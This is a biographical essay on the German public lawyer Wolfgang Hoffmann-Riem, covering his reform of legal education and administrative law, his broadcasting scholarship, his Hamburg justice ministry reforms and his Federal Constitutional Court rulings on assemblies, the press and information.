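# Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem: public law professor, constitutional judge and scholar of digital law

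## Legal training, the Hamburg professorship and the reform of administrative law

Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, born in Hannover in 1940, is a German public lawyer. He held a chair at the University of Hamburg from 1974 to 2008, and in those years he also directed a media research institute, headed Hamburg's justice ministry and sat as a judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. In all of these posts he was concerned with the practical question of how law and social change affect each other, and since about 2016 he has pursued it in writing on algorithms and artificial intelligence.

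Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, opens with a list of fundamental rights, such as free speech and free assembly, that bind every public authority. The Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe decides whether laws and official acts comply with it. The Court has two panels, called Senates, of eight judges each. For each case, one judge serves as rapporteur, preparing the file and drafting the decision. The rapporteur can shape the reasoning a good deal but has only one vote when the whole panel votes on the draft.

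### Education and first writings

German lawyers traditionally qualify in two stages, a system that dates back to eighteenth-century Prussia. They study law at university and take the first state examination. They then do practical training in courts, public offices and law firms before taking the second state examination, which qualifies them to become judges or attorneys. Those who want a professorship normally also complete a doctorate and the Habilitation, a postdoctoral qualification.

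Hoffmann-Riem studied law, sociology and economics in Hamburg, Freiburg, Munich and Berkeley, according to *Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem*, a profile by the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin, the institute for advanced study where he later spent a year. He received an LL.M., a master's degree in law, from Berkeley. He passed the first state examination in 1964 and the second in 1970, then practised as a lawyer for four years. His publisher, Mohr Siebeck, dates his doctorate to 1968 and his Habilitation to 1974. He took up the Hamburg chair of public law and public administration the same year.

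His first book, *Rechtsfragen der Währungsparität* ("Legal Questions of Currency Parity"), appeared in 1969 under the name Wolfgang Hoffmann. Under Bretton Woods, the post-war system of fixed exchange rates, governments declared a par value for their currencies, and changing it could make exports more expensive overnight. The book examines how German constitutional and administrative law and international law governed how the D-Mark's official exchange rate was set and implemented. A reviewer in *Kredit und Kapital* (*Buchbesprechungen*, 1969) wrote that German legal literature had so far lacked such an account, and thought an economist would want to go further and ask how the law could accommodate flexible or gradually adjusted rates.

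The book could plausibly be Hoffmann-Riem's doctoral thesis, since it came out a year after his doctorate. His own list of publications, the *Schriftenverzeichnis* (2024), records it as a volume in a series on banking law from an institute at the University of Cologne, but does not identify it as the thesis.

Most of the other early pieces concern political speech and the police. In 1967 he published articles on the content and limits of the freedom to demonstrate and on the task of the police at demonstrations. By 1969 he had also written about when officers may search people or hold them to establish their identity, and he had lectured on the subject at a police institute. Three decades later he returned to freedom of assembly as a rapporteur at the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe.

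### Single-phase legal education

When Hoffmann-Riem became a professor, Hamburg was about to try a different way of training lawyers. Students and trainees had been attacking the two-stage system since the 1960s, partly because of the profession's record under National Socialism. Critics argued that the old training produced supposedly neutral technicians who kept existing arrangements in place. *Wieso, weshalb, warum*, a 2013 article by van de Loo and Stehmeier in the law journal *Kritische Justiz*, attributes four aims to the reformers: better teaching, a closer link between theory and practice, the inclusion of the social sciences, and a shorter course.

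Parliament responded on 10 September 1971 with an experiment clause in the German Judiciary Act. It allowed the federal states for ten years to try single-phase training, which merged university study and practical training into one course. Bielefeld and the southern universities that took part mainly wanted to shorten and reorganise the course. Bremen, Hamburg and Hannover also wanted to bring the social sciences into the law curriculum.

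Hamburg set up a second law department for the purpose in the winter semester of 1974/75, next to the existing one. The course lasted six years, and students did most of their work in groups of 25 to 30. The conventional curriculum divides law into private, criminal and public law. The new department arranged its teaching by areas of life instead:

- work and the economy
- state and administration
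- family and social infrastructure
- deviant behaviour and social control

A heading such as "work and the economy" spans the old divisions, since closing a factory raises questions of contract, social insurance and sometimes criminal liability. For the final examination, students wrote one practical and one theoretical paper, then presented a case file orally and discussed it with the examiners, who also took earlier coursework into account.

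According to *Ein Hamburger Potpourri* (Zimmermann, 2020), a review of the Hamburg law faculty's centenary volume, Hoffmann-Riem helped to plan the model before he had a chair, as spokesman for the assistants in the old department, and became a founding member of the new one. He was the new department's spokesman from 1977 to 1979 and also wrote teaching material for it. A volume he edited in 1977 on social science in the study of law contains his teaching units on homelessness and media freedom, and a 1981 casebook includes problems on the photographing of police officers and the representation of journeymen in craft associations. Such cases require knowledge of social facts as well as statutes, such as what happens when someone takes out a camera at a demonstration or who holds the votes in a chamber of crafts.

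The department was poor. It began in a run-down hospital building in the Altona district and then moved into temporary wooden huts beside the main university building. It also had determined opponents, and Zimmermann notes that many were colleagues in the old department. The decision to end it came from the federal level. Parliament had extended the experiment clause to 15 September 1984, but the coalition of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats, in power since 1982, then allowed no further experiments. Students could enrol until 1985, and the last of them finished in the late 1990s. Zimmermann dates the merger of the two departments to 1998, while van de Loo and Stehmeier date the dissolution of the reform department to 2000.

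It is harder to say whether the experiment worked than either camp suggests. Dropout rates fell in the single-phase programmes, and commercial crammers, which many German law students rely on, played no part in them. But parliament ended the programmes before the nationwide evaluation that the reformers had expected could take place. Most people who have written about the programmes since have a stake in the answer. Van de Loo and Stehmeier want a similar reform, and Zimmermann studied in the old department and remembers his teachers there fondly.

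Hoffmann-Riem has returned to the subject several times. In 1990 he and three colleagues edited a volume whose subtitle presents the Hamburg experience as a basis for future reform. In 2016 he looked back on the Hamburg and Bremen programmes in a joint interview with Alfred Rinken, conducted by van de Loo. By 2019 the claim had become more modest, and his chapter in the centenary volume was titled "Eine Episode". As Zimmermann summarises it, the reform was an episode, but not in vain for the students or the teachers. Hans-Heinrich Trute, a former dean of the reunited faculty, also sees lasting effects, but describes an experiment that lacked a final willingness to learn. Leuphana University's *Leuphana Awards Honorary Doctorate to Former Constitutional Court Justice Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem* (2026) presents the university's own model law programme, which began in 2022, as a continuation of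 the Hamburg work. An announcement of an honour is bound to be generous, however, and the new programme has not changed the two-stage rule.

### Law judged by its effects

The teaching reform rested on Hoffmann-Riem's view, which he has held ever since, that law is a means of solving social problems. In his view, lawyers must interpret texts, but they must also judge a legal solution by its effects.

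Under Hoffmann-Riem's approach, lawyers study a rule's effects as well as its meaning. If a rule requires a permit before a factory may discharge waste water, a lawyer who deals only in interpretation asks what "discharge" means and whether this factory needs a permit. Hoffmann-Riem would have lawyers also ask whether such permits lead to cleaner rivers, whether the authority has enough staff to check them, and how firms get round them. A legislator needs the answers to choose an instrument. Where a statute leaves room for choice, an official or judge can use them to prefer a reading that serves the statute's purpose in practice. Hoffmann-Riem uses the word *Realbereich*, roughly "field of reality", for the part of social life in which a norm operates, and he expects lawyers to draw on sociology, economics and the natural sciences to understand it. A 2018 article calls the programme *wirkungsorientierte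 Rechtswissenschaft*, or effect-oriented legal scholarship.

Administrative law, which governs how public authorities deal with citizens, was the obvious place to apply this. German textbooks had long focused on individual official decisions, such as permits and bans, and on whether a court should strike them down. This left out much of what authorities do, including negotiating, subsidising, publishing information and handing tasks to private firms. In the late 1980s Hoffmann-Riem worked on one of these gaps, the use of mediators when an authority, a developer and the neighbours cannot agree. In 1990 he published an article that called the reform of general administrative law a task for scholarship, using environmental protection as its example.

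His main partner was Eberhard Schmidt-Aßmann, an administrative lawyer at Heidelberg. In 1993 they and Gunnar Folke Schuppert published a volume on the basic questions of reform. Nine more volumes had followed by 2004, covering topics including flexibility, efficiency, the organisation of authorities, European administrative law, the information society and, in the last volume, method. The 1996 volume, for example, treats public law and private law as systems that can each serve as a fallback where the other fails, so that a lawyer may ask which of them, or what mixture, would handle a given problem better.

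The results went into a handbook, *Grundlagen des Verwaltungsrechts* ("Foundations of Administrative Law"), which Hoffmann-Riem and Schmidt-Aßmann edited with Andreas Voßkuhle, later President of the Federal Constitutional Court. Some fifty authors contributed to the handbook, whose three volumes came out in 2006, 2008 and 2009, with a second edition in 2012 and 2013. It covers the usual subjects of administrative law, such as procedure and forms of action, but also staff, budgets, information and internal organisation, because these also determine what a statute achieves. In his profile at the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin, Hoffmann-Riem describes himself as a co-founder of this "New Administrative Law Scholarship" and says it is oriented towards *Steuerung*, or steering, meaning that it studies how law guides conduct towards public goals.

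### Regulated self-regulation

The state sometimes lacks the knowledge or staff to steer through detailed orders. Hoffmann-Riem coined the term "regulated self-regulation" for one answer, in which private actors make and apply their own rules within goals, procedures and sanctions set by the state. This arrangement lies between direct command, where the authority writes and enforces the rules, and pure self-regulation, where an industry regulates itself without state oversight. His interest in this approach came partly from the United States. In 1983 he published an article on the American debate about environmental policy. Its title set the state's responsibility for regulation beside the initiative of business. In 1984 he surveyed American regulatory reform more widely.

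The European Union's eco-audit scheme, adopted in 1993, fits the definition well. A company that joins first reviews the environmental impact of its site. It then adopts its own policy and targets, sets up a management system to meet them, audits the results and publishes a statement. The company regulates itself in taking these steps, but it does so within a public framework. Legislation prescribes the steps and commits the company to continual improvement, an independent verifier with state-supervised accreditation checks the statement, and a registration body can strike off a site that breaks the rules. The scheme makes use of the company's knowledge of its own machinery, which is better than any inspector's. Its weakness is that participation is voluntary and the company chooses its targets, so a cautious firm can satisfy every procedural requirement and improve very little. A great deal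 depends on how independent the verifier is and on whether companies mind losing their registration.

### Research on law and innovation

The second offshoot of the reform began in the 1980s, when politicians, including Chancellor Helmut Kohl, said that Germany was falling behind economically for want of innovation, and many blamed the legal system. Hoffmann-Riem recalls in *Innovation as a challenge* that this was when the subject caught his interest. He thought that if law was holding back important innovations, one had to ask which changes would make them possible while still avoiding their risks; he did not conclude that Germany simply needed less law.

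In 1995 he founded the Centre for Research in Law and Innovation at the University of Hamburg, which he chaired until 2012, according to Bucerius Law School's *Professor Dr. Dr. h.c. Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem*. Public office in Hamburg and then Karlsruhe soon took up much of his time, but a series of books began in 1998. Later volumes, several edited with Martin Eifert, covered telecommunications, intellectual property and responsibility for innovation. This research studies how law promotes, steers or hinders innovation, as well as innovation within law itself. By innovation he means social change, such as new forms of work or patient care, as much as technology.

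The work centres on two concepts. "Openness to innovation" concerns whether the law leaves enough room for something new to emerge, and "responsibility for innovation" concerns whether the law holds it to the public interest. The two are in tension, and the legislator has to regulate something before knowing what it will be. Hoffmann-Riem holds that law can only make innovations possible, not force them. This view favours rules that set a goal and a procedure but leave the solution open, as regulated self-regulation does.

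### The dispute over doctrine

The main objection to this approach comes from lawyers who see their discipline's strength in doctrine, the ordered system of concepts by which German courts and scholars connect one case with the next. Doctrine makes decisions predictable and gives citizens grounds to challenge officials. Once effects count as well, the critics argue, an official's forecast of what will work may displace what parliament enacted. They also argue that lawyers, who are not trained to judge a regression or a survey, will tend to pick the study that suits the result they already favour and so give that result undeserved scientific authority.

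Defenders reply that lawyers cannot avoid such judgments. German constitutional law requires that a measure restricting a fundamental right be suitable and necessary for its purpose, and whether it is suitable depends on facts and predictions. A judge who refuses to consult research answers that question from everyday assumptions. Hoffmann-Riem discussed such assumptions in a 2016 article on extra-legal knowledge, everyday theories and rules of thumb in administrative law. The reformers also say that they want to add to doctrine, and the space their handbook gives to procedure and forms of action supports this claim.

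The reply is strong on the first point. If the law requires a judgment about whether a measure works, knowledge about effects belongs in legal reasoning, and the wording of the statute can still limit how an official uses it. The reply is much weaker on competence. The fact that lawyers must make empirical judgments does not show that they make them well, and a judge who relies on one badly chosen study may do worse than a judge who uses none. The Hamburg reformers tried to address this by teaching future lawyers social science from the start. But the course closed to new students in 1985, and without the evaluation nobody can say whether its graduates read evidence better than graduates of the neighbouring department.

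## Media research and the Hamburg justice ministry, 1979 to 1999

Hoffmann-Riem wanted lawyers to work with social scientists, and in 1979 he became director of the Hans-Bredow-Institut, a media research institute affiliated with the University of Hamburg, where they could do so. According to the institute's *Prof. Dr. Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, LL.M*, he held the post until September 1995, when he became Hamburg's Senator for Justice. He returned to the institute in July 1998 as chairman of its newly created executive board and stayed until December 1999, when he joined the Federal Constitutional Court.

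Hoffmann-Riem had already published two books on editorial statutes, in 1972 and 1975. These statutes are agreements that give journalists a say against their own management. The second book, written with Udo Branahl, combined legal analysis with social research. Inside a media company, an owner is more likely than a minister to threaten a journalist's independence, an idea that also recurs in his work on broadcasting.

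### Broadcasting freedom through organisation

West German television in 1979 was public. Viewers paid a fee, and councils with members from parties, churches, unions and other groups supervised the stations. One reason for this arrangement was the shortage of frequencies, which cable and satellite ended. In January 1984 a cable trial in Ludwigshafen opened the way for private channels. Other trials followed, including one in Dortmund, for which Hoffmann-Riem studied how Britain, France and the United States supervised their broadcasters. The federal states, which are responsible for broadcasting in Germany, had to decide on what terms to admit private channels.

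Article 5 of the Basic Law guarantees the freedom of broadcasting without specifying whose freedom it is. Hoffmann-Riem gave his answer in the title of a 1979 book on the new act for Radio Bremen, *Rundfunkfreiheit durch Rundfunkorganisation* ("Broadcasting Freedom through Broadcasting Organisation"). Broadcasters pass on other people's opinions, but they also help to form opinion by choosing the topics, the guests and the order of the news. A government, owner or large advertiser that controls a station has power over what others learn. Without regulation, that power goes to those with the money to broadcast. The legislator therefore has to organise broadcasting so that no one group dominates, with rules on council membership, the protection of journalists and funding, but without interfering in the programmes.

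Hoffmann-Riem studied the United States because it had the longest experience of a broadcasting market. *Kommerzielles Fernsehen* ("Commercial Television", 1981) describes American broadcasting as a conflict between the economic use of broadcasting and the state's responsibility to regulate it. Stations earned their income by selling their audiences to advertisers. American law treated each station as a trustee of the public, and the Federal Communications Commission could refuse to renew its licence, but it very rarely did.

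A simple example shows how this can narrow the range of programmes. Suppose that 70 of every 100 viewers want light entertainment, 20 want documentaries and 10 want programmes in a minority language. If three channels all show entertainment, each draws about 23 viewers. A channel that switched to documentaries would draw only 20, so none switches, and 30 viewers get nothing they want. If four channels all showed entertainment, each would draw only 17.5 viewers, so one would gain viewers by switching to documentaries. It would take about ten channels before one served the 10 viewers who want minority-language programmes.

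Cable and satellite were expected to carry far more than ten channels, which also supported the other side's case. Many constitutional lawyers argued that broadcasting freedom is primarily the right of a person who wants to broadcast, just as press freedom is the right of a person who wants to print. Nobody needs a licence to start a newspaper, and the press is still considered free. On this view, the state may restrict private broadcasters only for good reason, and the shortage of frequencies was ceasing to be one. Critics could also point to the risks of letting governments organise broadcasting. In 1978 Schleswig-Holstein's government, which had complained of slanted coverage, gave notice on the treaty behind NDR, Hamburg's public broadcaster. Hoffmann-Riem co-edited a book on the affair.

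He answered that the guarantee also protects the audience, because people need varied information to form an opinion. A private right to broadcast serves that purpose only if the law prevents a few owners from buying most of the channels. His argument is convincing about ownership, because a hundred channels with two owners do not provide a hundred independent opinions. He later applied the same concern to online platforms. The argument is less convincing about the state. Rules on the membership of a broadcasting council can limit party influence, but politicians write those rules, and the NDR affair showed that politicians could threaten the broadcaster itself.

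The Federal Constitutional Court took a position closer to his. In June 1981 it struck down a Saarland law that allowed private broadcasting without adequate rules on diversity, and held that legislators would have to provide such rules even if frequencies were no longer scarce. In 1986 it made a concession to the other side, ruling that the states could require less of private channels as long as the public broadcasters supplied a full basic service. This "dual system" has remained the German model. The Court returned to it in a 2007 judgment on the broadcasting fee, when Hoffmann-Riem was on the bench.

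### Six countries compared

By the 1990s private television had arrived, and the question was how to supervise it. In *Regulating Media* (1996) Hoffmann-Riem compared the licensing and supervision of public and commercial broadcasting in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, France and Germany. He looked at how far the state had shaped the rules, what the regulators' techniques achieved and how the authorities reacted. Supervision had changed considerably in most Western countries since the start of the decade.

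He describes the change as a move from a trustee model, in which a broadcaster owes the public a certain kind of service in return for its licence, to a market model, in which the authorities mainly keep competition open and expect it to give viewers what they want. In Britain, for example, the regulator used to award regional commercial licences on the merits of the proposed service. Under the Broadcasting Act of 1990, they went in principle to the highest bidder among those who passed a quality test. Hoffmann-Riem had already called such developments "erosions" of broadcasting law in the title of a 1990 book on Western Europe.

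The comparison does not fully support the judgment this word implies. Technology, ownership and law all changed at about the same time in these countries, so the study is better evidence of how regulators behaved than of what viewers lost.

Governments and parliaments asked for Hoffmann-Riem's advice throughout these years. He sat on Baden-Württemberg's expert commission on new media and on the Bundestag's inquiry into new information and communication technologies. Federal President Richard von Weizsäcker appointed him to a commission on responsibility in the media. A report for the Federal President on the state of television appeared as a book in 1995. It had seven authors, including Ernst-Joachim Mestmäcker, a leading competition lawyer who trusted markets much more than Hoffmann-Riem did. Hoffmann-Riem also commented on plans for public broadcasting in the former East Germany, and in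 1994 he co-edited a bilingual volume on broadcasting law in Russia.

### A senator without a party

Hamburg is both a city and a federal state. The First Mayor heads its government, the Senate, whose ministers are called senators. A professor without a party could join the Senate because of an unusual election.

Markus Wegner, one of several Christian Democrats who had gone to court over their party's internal practices, founded the Statt Party ("Instead Party") to run in Hamburg's 1993 election. It won 5.6% of the vote, and the Social Democrats lost their majority. According to the encyclopedia article *1993 Hamburg state election*, the two parties signed a "cooperation" agreement instead of forming a coalition. The Statt Party supported a minority government under First Mayor Henning Voscherau and nominated two senators who were not party members. Its first justice senator, Klaus Hardraht,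 left for a ministry in Saxony in 1995, and Hoffmann-Riem replaced him that September.

In June 1995, the newspaper taz reported that the parliamentary group of the Statt Party, which had nominated Hoffmann-Riem as senator, had dissolved and that the governing alliance was in crisis. The group's remaining members kept the government going, but Hoffmann-Riem did not always side with them. In July 1996, they wanted Hamburg to abstain in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, on Chancellor Kohl's package of cuts to sick pay and other benefits. Hoffmann-Riem supported renegotiating the package, which he thought would probably burden the states with new costs, but he opposed rejecting it outright. Hamburg then voted to renegotiate. According to Bucerius Law School, Hoffmann-Riem also chaired the Bundesrat's legal committee.

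The Statt Party lost all its seats in the election of 21 September 1997 and so could no longer nominate him. The Social Democrats formed a coalition with the Greens under Ortwin Runde. *Hamburger Senate seit 1945*, an official list of the city's governments, dates the new Senate to 12 November and lists the Social Democrat Lore Maria Peschel-Gutzeit as head of the justice ministry. She had already held the post before 1993.

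### Justiz 2000

Less than three months after taking office, Hoffmann-Riem invited court staff to help plan the courts' reform. On 28 November 1995, in the hall of the land registry, he presented his ideas under the motto "Let there be light". The project, Justiz 2000, covered 11 courts, two prosecutors' offices, 12 prisons and the ministry itself, which employed about 5,700 people in total, including about 700 judges. The fullest account is the ministry's final report, *Moderne Justiz in Hamburg* (Justizbehörde Hamburg, 2001).

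The old arrangement was so centralised that a court had to apply to the ministry for a table or a chair. Hoffmann-Riem wanted the courts to make such decisions themselves. More generally, he wanted whoever was responsible for a task to have the power and money to carry it out. In March 1996, 123 people from all parts of the service met to argue about budgets and lost files. Working groups followed, and a formal order set up the project in September.

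The ministry began by giving the courts and prosecutors their own staff budgets in February 1997, in the middle of a quarter and before anyone had developed the tools to plan with them. The finance ministry's forecasts swung wildly from month to month, which made people angry. The courts took over purchasing materials the same year and most other non-staff spending in 1998. Regular budget conferences let them help one another when one ran short.

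In August 1997 the project's steering group left overall planning and shared applications to the ministry, and the courts began to choose their own hardware and software. Some of the ministry's specialists moved to the courts. That month the regional court opened another of its "tandem" offices, in which 17 support staff worked with 15 judges and could stand in for one another. From November, notaries and other authorised users could read land registry entries online, and the time needed for new entries fell to two weeks.

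Much of the rest was done under Peschel-Gutzeit, who continued the project. In August 1999 the finance court began a pilot scheme for filing lawsuits by email, the first in Germany. In December the Hamburg local court introduced cost accounting, which let it calculate the average cost of each type of case.

### What the judges feared

Many judges had dreaded something like cost accounting from the start. The Basic Law makes judges independent, so no minister may tell them how to decide a case, but a budget can still put pressure on them. If judges learn that a certain kind of case costs twice as much in their branch as in another, they may begin to wonder whether they should hear an extra expert witness.

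In 1997 a rumour spread through the courts that the ministry wanted to steer them by performance figures, and agitated judges telephoned the Senator. The rumour arose from a staff paper on quality circles, groups in which colleagues discuss how to improve their work. In autumn 1998, judges of the administrative court offered more considered criticism in two reports on the "new steering model", a management method that German cities were then adopting from business. They concluded that a court could use it only to a very limited extent, and warned that detailed controls extending to individual cases would endanger judicial independence. Others suspected the ministry of a trick, handing over responsibility just as the money ran out. The justice system did have to save almost 74 million marks a year between 1994 and 2001, nearly a tenth of its budget.

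Hoffmann-Riem replied at the project's closing conference in November 2000, by which time he was a constitutional judge. He said that he had not started the reform to save money. Pressure to save had threatened to paralyse the courts, and he had not wanted it to distract them from the more important job of keeping the justice system viable. He believed in decentralised responsibility and would have wanted it even if money had been plentiful. He had meant it as an offer, but the courts were suspicious, partly because people who take responsibility can no longer blame others when things go wrong. He added that smaller units needed more scrutiny of their own work, which could be unpleasant.

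This answers only the half of the complaint that concerned his motives. A system built with the best intentions can still put pressure on a judge. The ministry's later decisions, under his successor, are a better answer. It made no performance agreements with courts about their judicial work, although it made them with prisons. The local court keeps its detailed cost figures, and the ministry sees only summaries. The figures compare types of case and branches of the court, not individual judges. These limits remove most of the danger of pressure from the minister, though a judge may still feel some from the court's own management.

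In 2001 Justizbehörde Hamburg, the justice ministry, reported that managing their own budgets had become routine for the courts. The ministry was celebrating its own project, but it also printed doubts from Wilhelm Rapp, president of the higher regional court and by his own account a convert, who said that many colleagues remained sceptical and many did not care. The reorganisation of the local court continued for years. Justiz Hamburg, the city's court administration, records that by 2005 every district branch was handling family cases. The larger idea of courts that answer directly to parliament, with no ministry above them, made no progress. Peschel-Gutzeit supported it, but when she put it to the presidents of the higher administrative courts, nearly all of them rejected it.

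### Prisons and criminal policy

The prisons adopted self-management more readily than the courts did. Under the old system they hoarded supplies because nobody knew when the central office would send more, and they could stop once they did their own buying. Glasmoor prison was allowed to keep half of what its workshops earned above a set amount, and it invested the money in them. By November 1997 the workshops had so many orders that the prison moved prisoners there from housekeeping jobs. At Glasmoor and two other prisons, annual operating costs fell about 22%, from 2.04 million marks in 1996 to 1.59 million in 1999. Staff had gone through the energy and water bills, which some prisons had never seen before. There is no comparison with prisons outside the scheme, but a saving on water is plausible because nobody had measured its use before.

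The most disputed measure was a plan to give clean needles to prisoners who inject drugs, because they were infecting one another with HIV and hepatitis by sharing needles. The plan predated Hoffmann-Riem's term. In April 1995 taz reported that prison officers were threatening to resist it because they did not want syringe machines in the building as long as they also had to search prisoners for drugs. The trial went ahead in 1996 in one Hamburg prison, where men and women could exchange used syringes for sterile ones. Researchers from KFN, a criminological institute in Lower Saxony, collected data before and after the trial began in order to evaluate it, according to KFN's *Needle exchange programme in the City of Hamburg prison system*.

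The officers had a point, since the state was forbidding drug use while supplying the equipment for it. But Hoffmann-Riem would judge any rule by its effects, and a ban that leaves prisoners injecting with shared needles has spread disease without stopping the drug use.

In his 2000 book on crime, *Kriminalpolitik ist Gesellschaftspolitik* (roughly "Criminal Policy Is Policy for Society"), he argued that how a state deals with crime is part of how it shapes social life as a whole, so punishment is one instrument among several and often not the most effective. The idea has a long history in Germany, where the penal reformer Franz von Liszt argued around 1900 that good social policy was the best criminal policy. Its weakness is that people also expect wrongdoing to be punished whatever the effect on future crime, and a policy justified only by its effects does little to meet that expectation.

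In Hamburg's 2001 election, Ronald Schill, a judge known for harsh sentences, won 19.4% of the vote with a new party that campaigned on crime. The Christian Democrats and Free Democrats formed a government with him. The coalition agreement abolished the needle exchange, according to Tibor Harrach, who regards it as a success ended for ideological reasons. The new justice senator, Roger Kusch, helped dismantle the syringe machines in front of the press.

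## Judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, 1999 to 2008

The Bundestag elects half of the Federal Constitutional Court's judges and the Bundesrat the other half, each by a two-thirds majority, so a party needs its rivals' consent and rarely nominates anyone they would find unacceptable. In 1999 the Social Democrats nominated Hoffmann-Riem, who still belonged to no party, and the Bundesrat elected him. He joined the First Senate on 16 December 1999 as Dieter Grimm's successor and left on 2 April 2008.

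Hoffmann-Riem was responsible for cases on free speech, the press, broadcasting, assemblies, privacy, data protection and competition law. His publication list has an appendix of the 33 decisions he prepared as rapporteur, nearly all of them by the full Senate. They range from shop opening hours and life insurance to photographs of Princess Caroline of Monaco. The whole panel made each ruling and was sometimes divided. The list omits the many urgent or minor cases that chambers of three judges decided, and one of the sharpest disputes of his time at the Court began in a chamber.

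### Marches by neo-Nazis

The freedom to demonstrate, one of Hoffmann-Riem's first subjects, arose again at the Court when far-right groups filed urgent applications, often only days before a march. The Higher Administrative Court in Münster, the top administrative court of North Rhine-Westphalia, regularly upheld police bans on these marches, and the Constitutional Court regularly lifted them, as Lippa recounts in *Heß-Aufmarsch in Wunsiedel*.

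The Münster judges argued that the Basic Law was a response to National Socialism, so its freedoms could not protect people who promote Nazi ideas. In their view, the police could ban a march by such people as a danger to "public order". In German police law, this term covers the unwritten rules that most people consider indispensable for living together.

The Constitutional Court held that the state may restrict an opinion only through a general law, one that protects some interest without singling out a point of view. The public lawyer Ralf Poscher (2005) defended this line before a Bundestag committee in *Stellungnahme zu dem Gesetzentwurf zur Änderung des Versammlungsgesetzes und des Strafgesetzbuches*. Citizens must obey the constitution but need not believe in it. The Basic Law provides for bans on parties and associations as a defence against organised enemies, but with strict procedures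 that a police order issued under "public order" would bypass. Public order can still justify conditions on how people march, such as bans on marching in formation or wearing clothing that resembles a uniform. Poscher explained that it cannot normally justify conditions on the message, because telling a march to stand for something else amounts to banning it. The Court did accept special protection for Holocaust Memorial Day.

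The dispute came to a head in Bochum, where the far-right party NPD wanted to march against public funding for a new synagogue. Nazis had burned down the old one in November 1938. The Münster court would not allow the march, as JTA reported in *A German court banned right-wing extremists from protesting*. On 23 June 2004 the full First Senate, with Hoffmann-Riem as rapporteur, lifted the ban, holding that authorities may ban an assembly because of what people will say there only if saying it would be a crime. Three days later about 250 people marched. Seto (2004), in *Antifas ohne Baseballschläger*, quotes the line that Jews who wanted the state to pay for a synagogue should build it in Israel.

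Even a single civil liberties group, the Humanistische Union, published opposing views. In *Meinungsfreiheit ist kein Freibrief für Rechtsextremisten*, its chairman, Reinhard Mokros, said that the judges wanted to protect free speech, not strengthen the NPD, and had shown how authorities could step in to protect other people's rights. But *Änderung des Versammlungsrechts gegen rechtsextremistische Demonstrationen*, an article in the group's newsletter, called the march a shameful breach of a taboo, committed with the Court's approval, and described the law that permitted it as historically blind.

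The newsletter was right about the injury to Bochum's Jewish community, and the Senate's doctrine does not lessen it. But the Münster solution would have let a police authority decide, within days and without a statute, which political ideas lie outside the constitution. If parliament wants such a limit, it should have to put it in a statute and defend it.

Parliament did so in 2005 with a new paragraph of the Criminal Code, which punishes anyone who publicly approves of, glorifies or justifies Nazi rule in a way that disturbs the public peace and violates the victims' dignity. The main target was the annual gathering of thousands of neo-Nazis at the grave of Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, in the Bavarian town of Wunsiedel. In August 2005 a chamber of the Constitutional Court refused to let the march go ahead (*BVerfG 1 BvQ 25/05*, 2005).

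The new paragraph plainly singles out one point of view, which the 2004 decision seemed to rule out. The Federal Administrative Court treated it as a general law. The Federal Constitutional Court (2009), by then without Hoffmann-Riem, disagreed but upheld it as an exception that only the history of Nazi rule could justify. The marchers therefore lost, but the court also rejected the Münster theory by denying that the Basic Law contains a general anti-Nazi principle. In *Keine Freiheit für die Feinde der Freiheit?*, Barczak (2010) called the reasoning doctrinally doubtful and constructed to fit the result, and added that a student would hardly pass an exam with it. Outside this exception, the 2004 decision still stands. In *Die Corona der Coronaleugner und das Versammlungsrecht* (2020), Gusy observed that German courts take great care to stop officials from suppressing far-right opinions.

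Hoffmann-Riem kept working on assembly law after he left the court. He initiated and co-wrote a model assembly act for the federal states, which had become responsible for this area of law in 2006. The act was published in 2011 and has since appeared in Korean, Turkish and Portuguese, among other languages.

### Press and broadcasting

In 2005 the magazine *Cicero* printed an article about the terrorist Abu Musab al-Zarqawi that quoted a confidential report by the Federal Criminal Police Office. Prosecutors could not find the official who had leaked it. They accused the journalists of aiding the leak and searched the editorial office. On 27 February 2007 the Senate held that the search violated the freedom of the press. Publishing a secret document does not by itself make a journalist a suspect, because otherwise prosecutors could accuse any journalist with a good source and search the files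 to identify that source. Prosecutors need specific evidence that the official wanted the material published. Parliament went further in 2012 and exempted journalists from punishment for merely receiving, evaluating or publishing such secrets.

The judgment of 11 September 2007 on the broadcasting fee was closer to Hoffmann-Riem's earlier research. An independent commission had recommended raising the monthly fee by €1.09, but the states raised it by only €0.88. The Senate ruled that parliaments may depart from the commission's figure only for reasons such as the burden on households, and that they must state those reasons so that others can check them. This rule is meant to prevent politicians from using the budget to punish programmes they dislike. The states' reasons did not meet this standard, so the Senate found that the states had infringed broadcasting freedom.

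Critics object that elected parliaments lose control of a broadcasting fee that almost everyone has to pay. They could also point out that Hoffmann-Riem, the rapporteur, had argued for organised protection of broadcasters since the 1970s. But the Court had laid down the principle in 1994, before he joined, and relied on it again in 2021, when it provisionally ordered a higher fee after Saxony-Anhalt had blocked an increase.

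### What a right covers: the wine list

In 1985 inspectors found diethylene glycol, a chemical used in antifreeze, in Austrian and some German wines. The federal health ministry published a list of the contaminated wines and their bottlers. Some bottlers complained that no statute allowed the ministry to publish the list and that it had damaged their business.

German courts usually examine such a case in stages. They first ask whether the conduct falls within the scope of a right and whether the state has encroached on it. If so, they ask whether the state had a statutory basis and acted proportionately. Most lawyers would have expected the bottlers' case to reach that last stage, where the missing statute would have been a problem. On 26 June 2002 the Senate decided the case at an earlier stage. It held that freedom of occupation does not shield a firm from correct and factual information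 that matters to the market. As long as the government acts within its responsibilities and does not use information as a substitute for a ban, it does not encroach on the right, so it needs no specific statute.

Wolfgang Kahl, a public lawyer, attacked this approach in the journal *Der Staat* in 2004 as part of a trend towards narrow definitions of what rights guarantee. He preferred a wide scope because it forces the state to justify itself openly. A judge who narrows the right at the outset, he argued, weighs the interests without saying so and deprives the citizen of the requirement of a statutory basis and the proportionality test. Hoffmann-Riem replied in the same issue that if almost any disadvantage counts as an encroachment, nearly every case ends in a balancing of interests that can come out either way. He considered it more rational to ask first what a particular right is meant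 to guarantee, given the part of social life it governs.

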